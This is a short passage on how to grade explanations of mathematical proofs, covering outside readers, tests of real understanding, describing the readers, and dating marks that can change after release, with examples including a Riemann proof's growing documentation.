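Several people should judge the explanation, including some from outside the immediate field. Their opinion of its clarity is not enough, because fluent text can give readers a false sense of understanding. A grader can also ask them to explain why an assumption is necessary or to apply the method to a nearby problem. The report should also describe the readers, since Thurston found that he could explain some parts of one of his proofs to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts.

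Marks for explanation and reuse should be dated because they can change after a proof is released. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem because it contributed to understanding and other mathematicians later built on it, which nobody could have known on the day it appeared. On November 20, the Riemann proof had only a four-page note. By December 2 it also had an atlas, a 265-page guide and Holtz's short derivation, but its mark for correctness had not changed since the day after its release.
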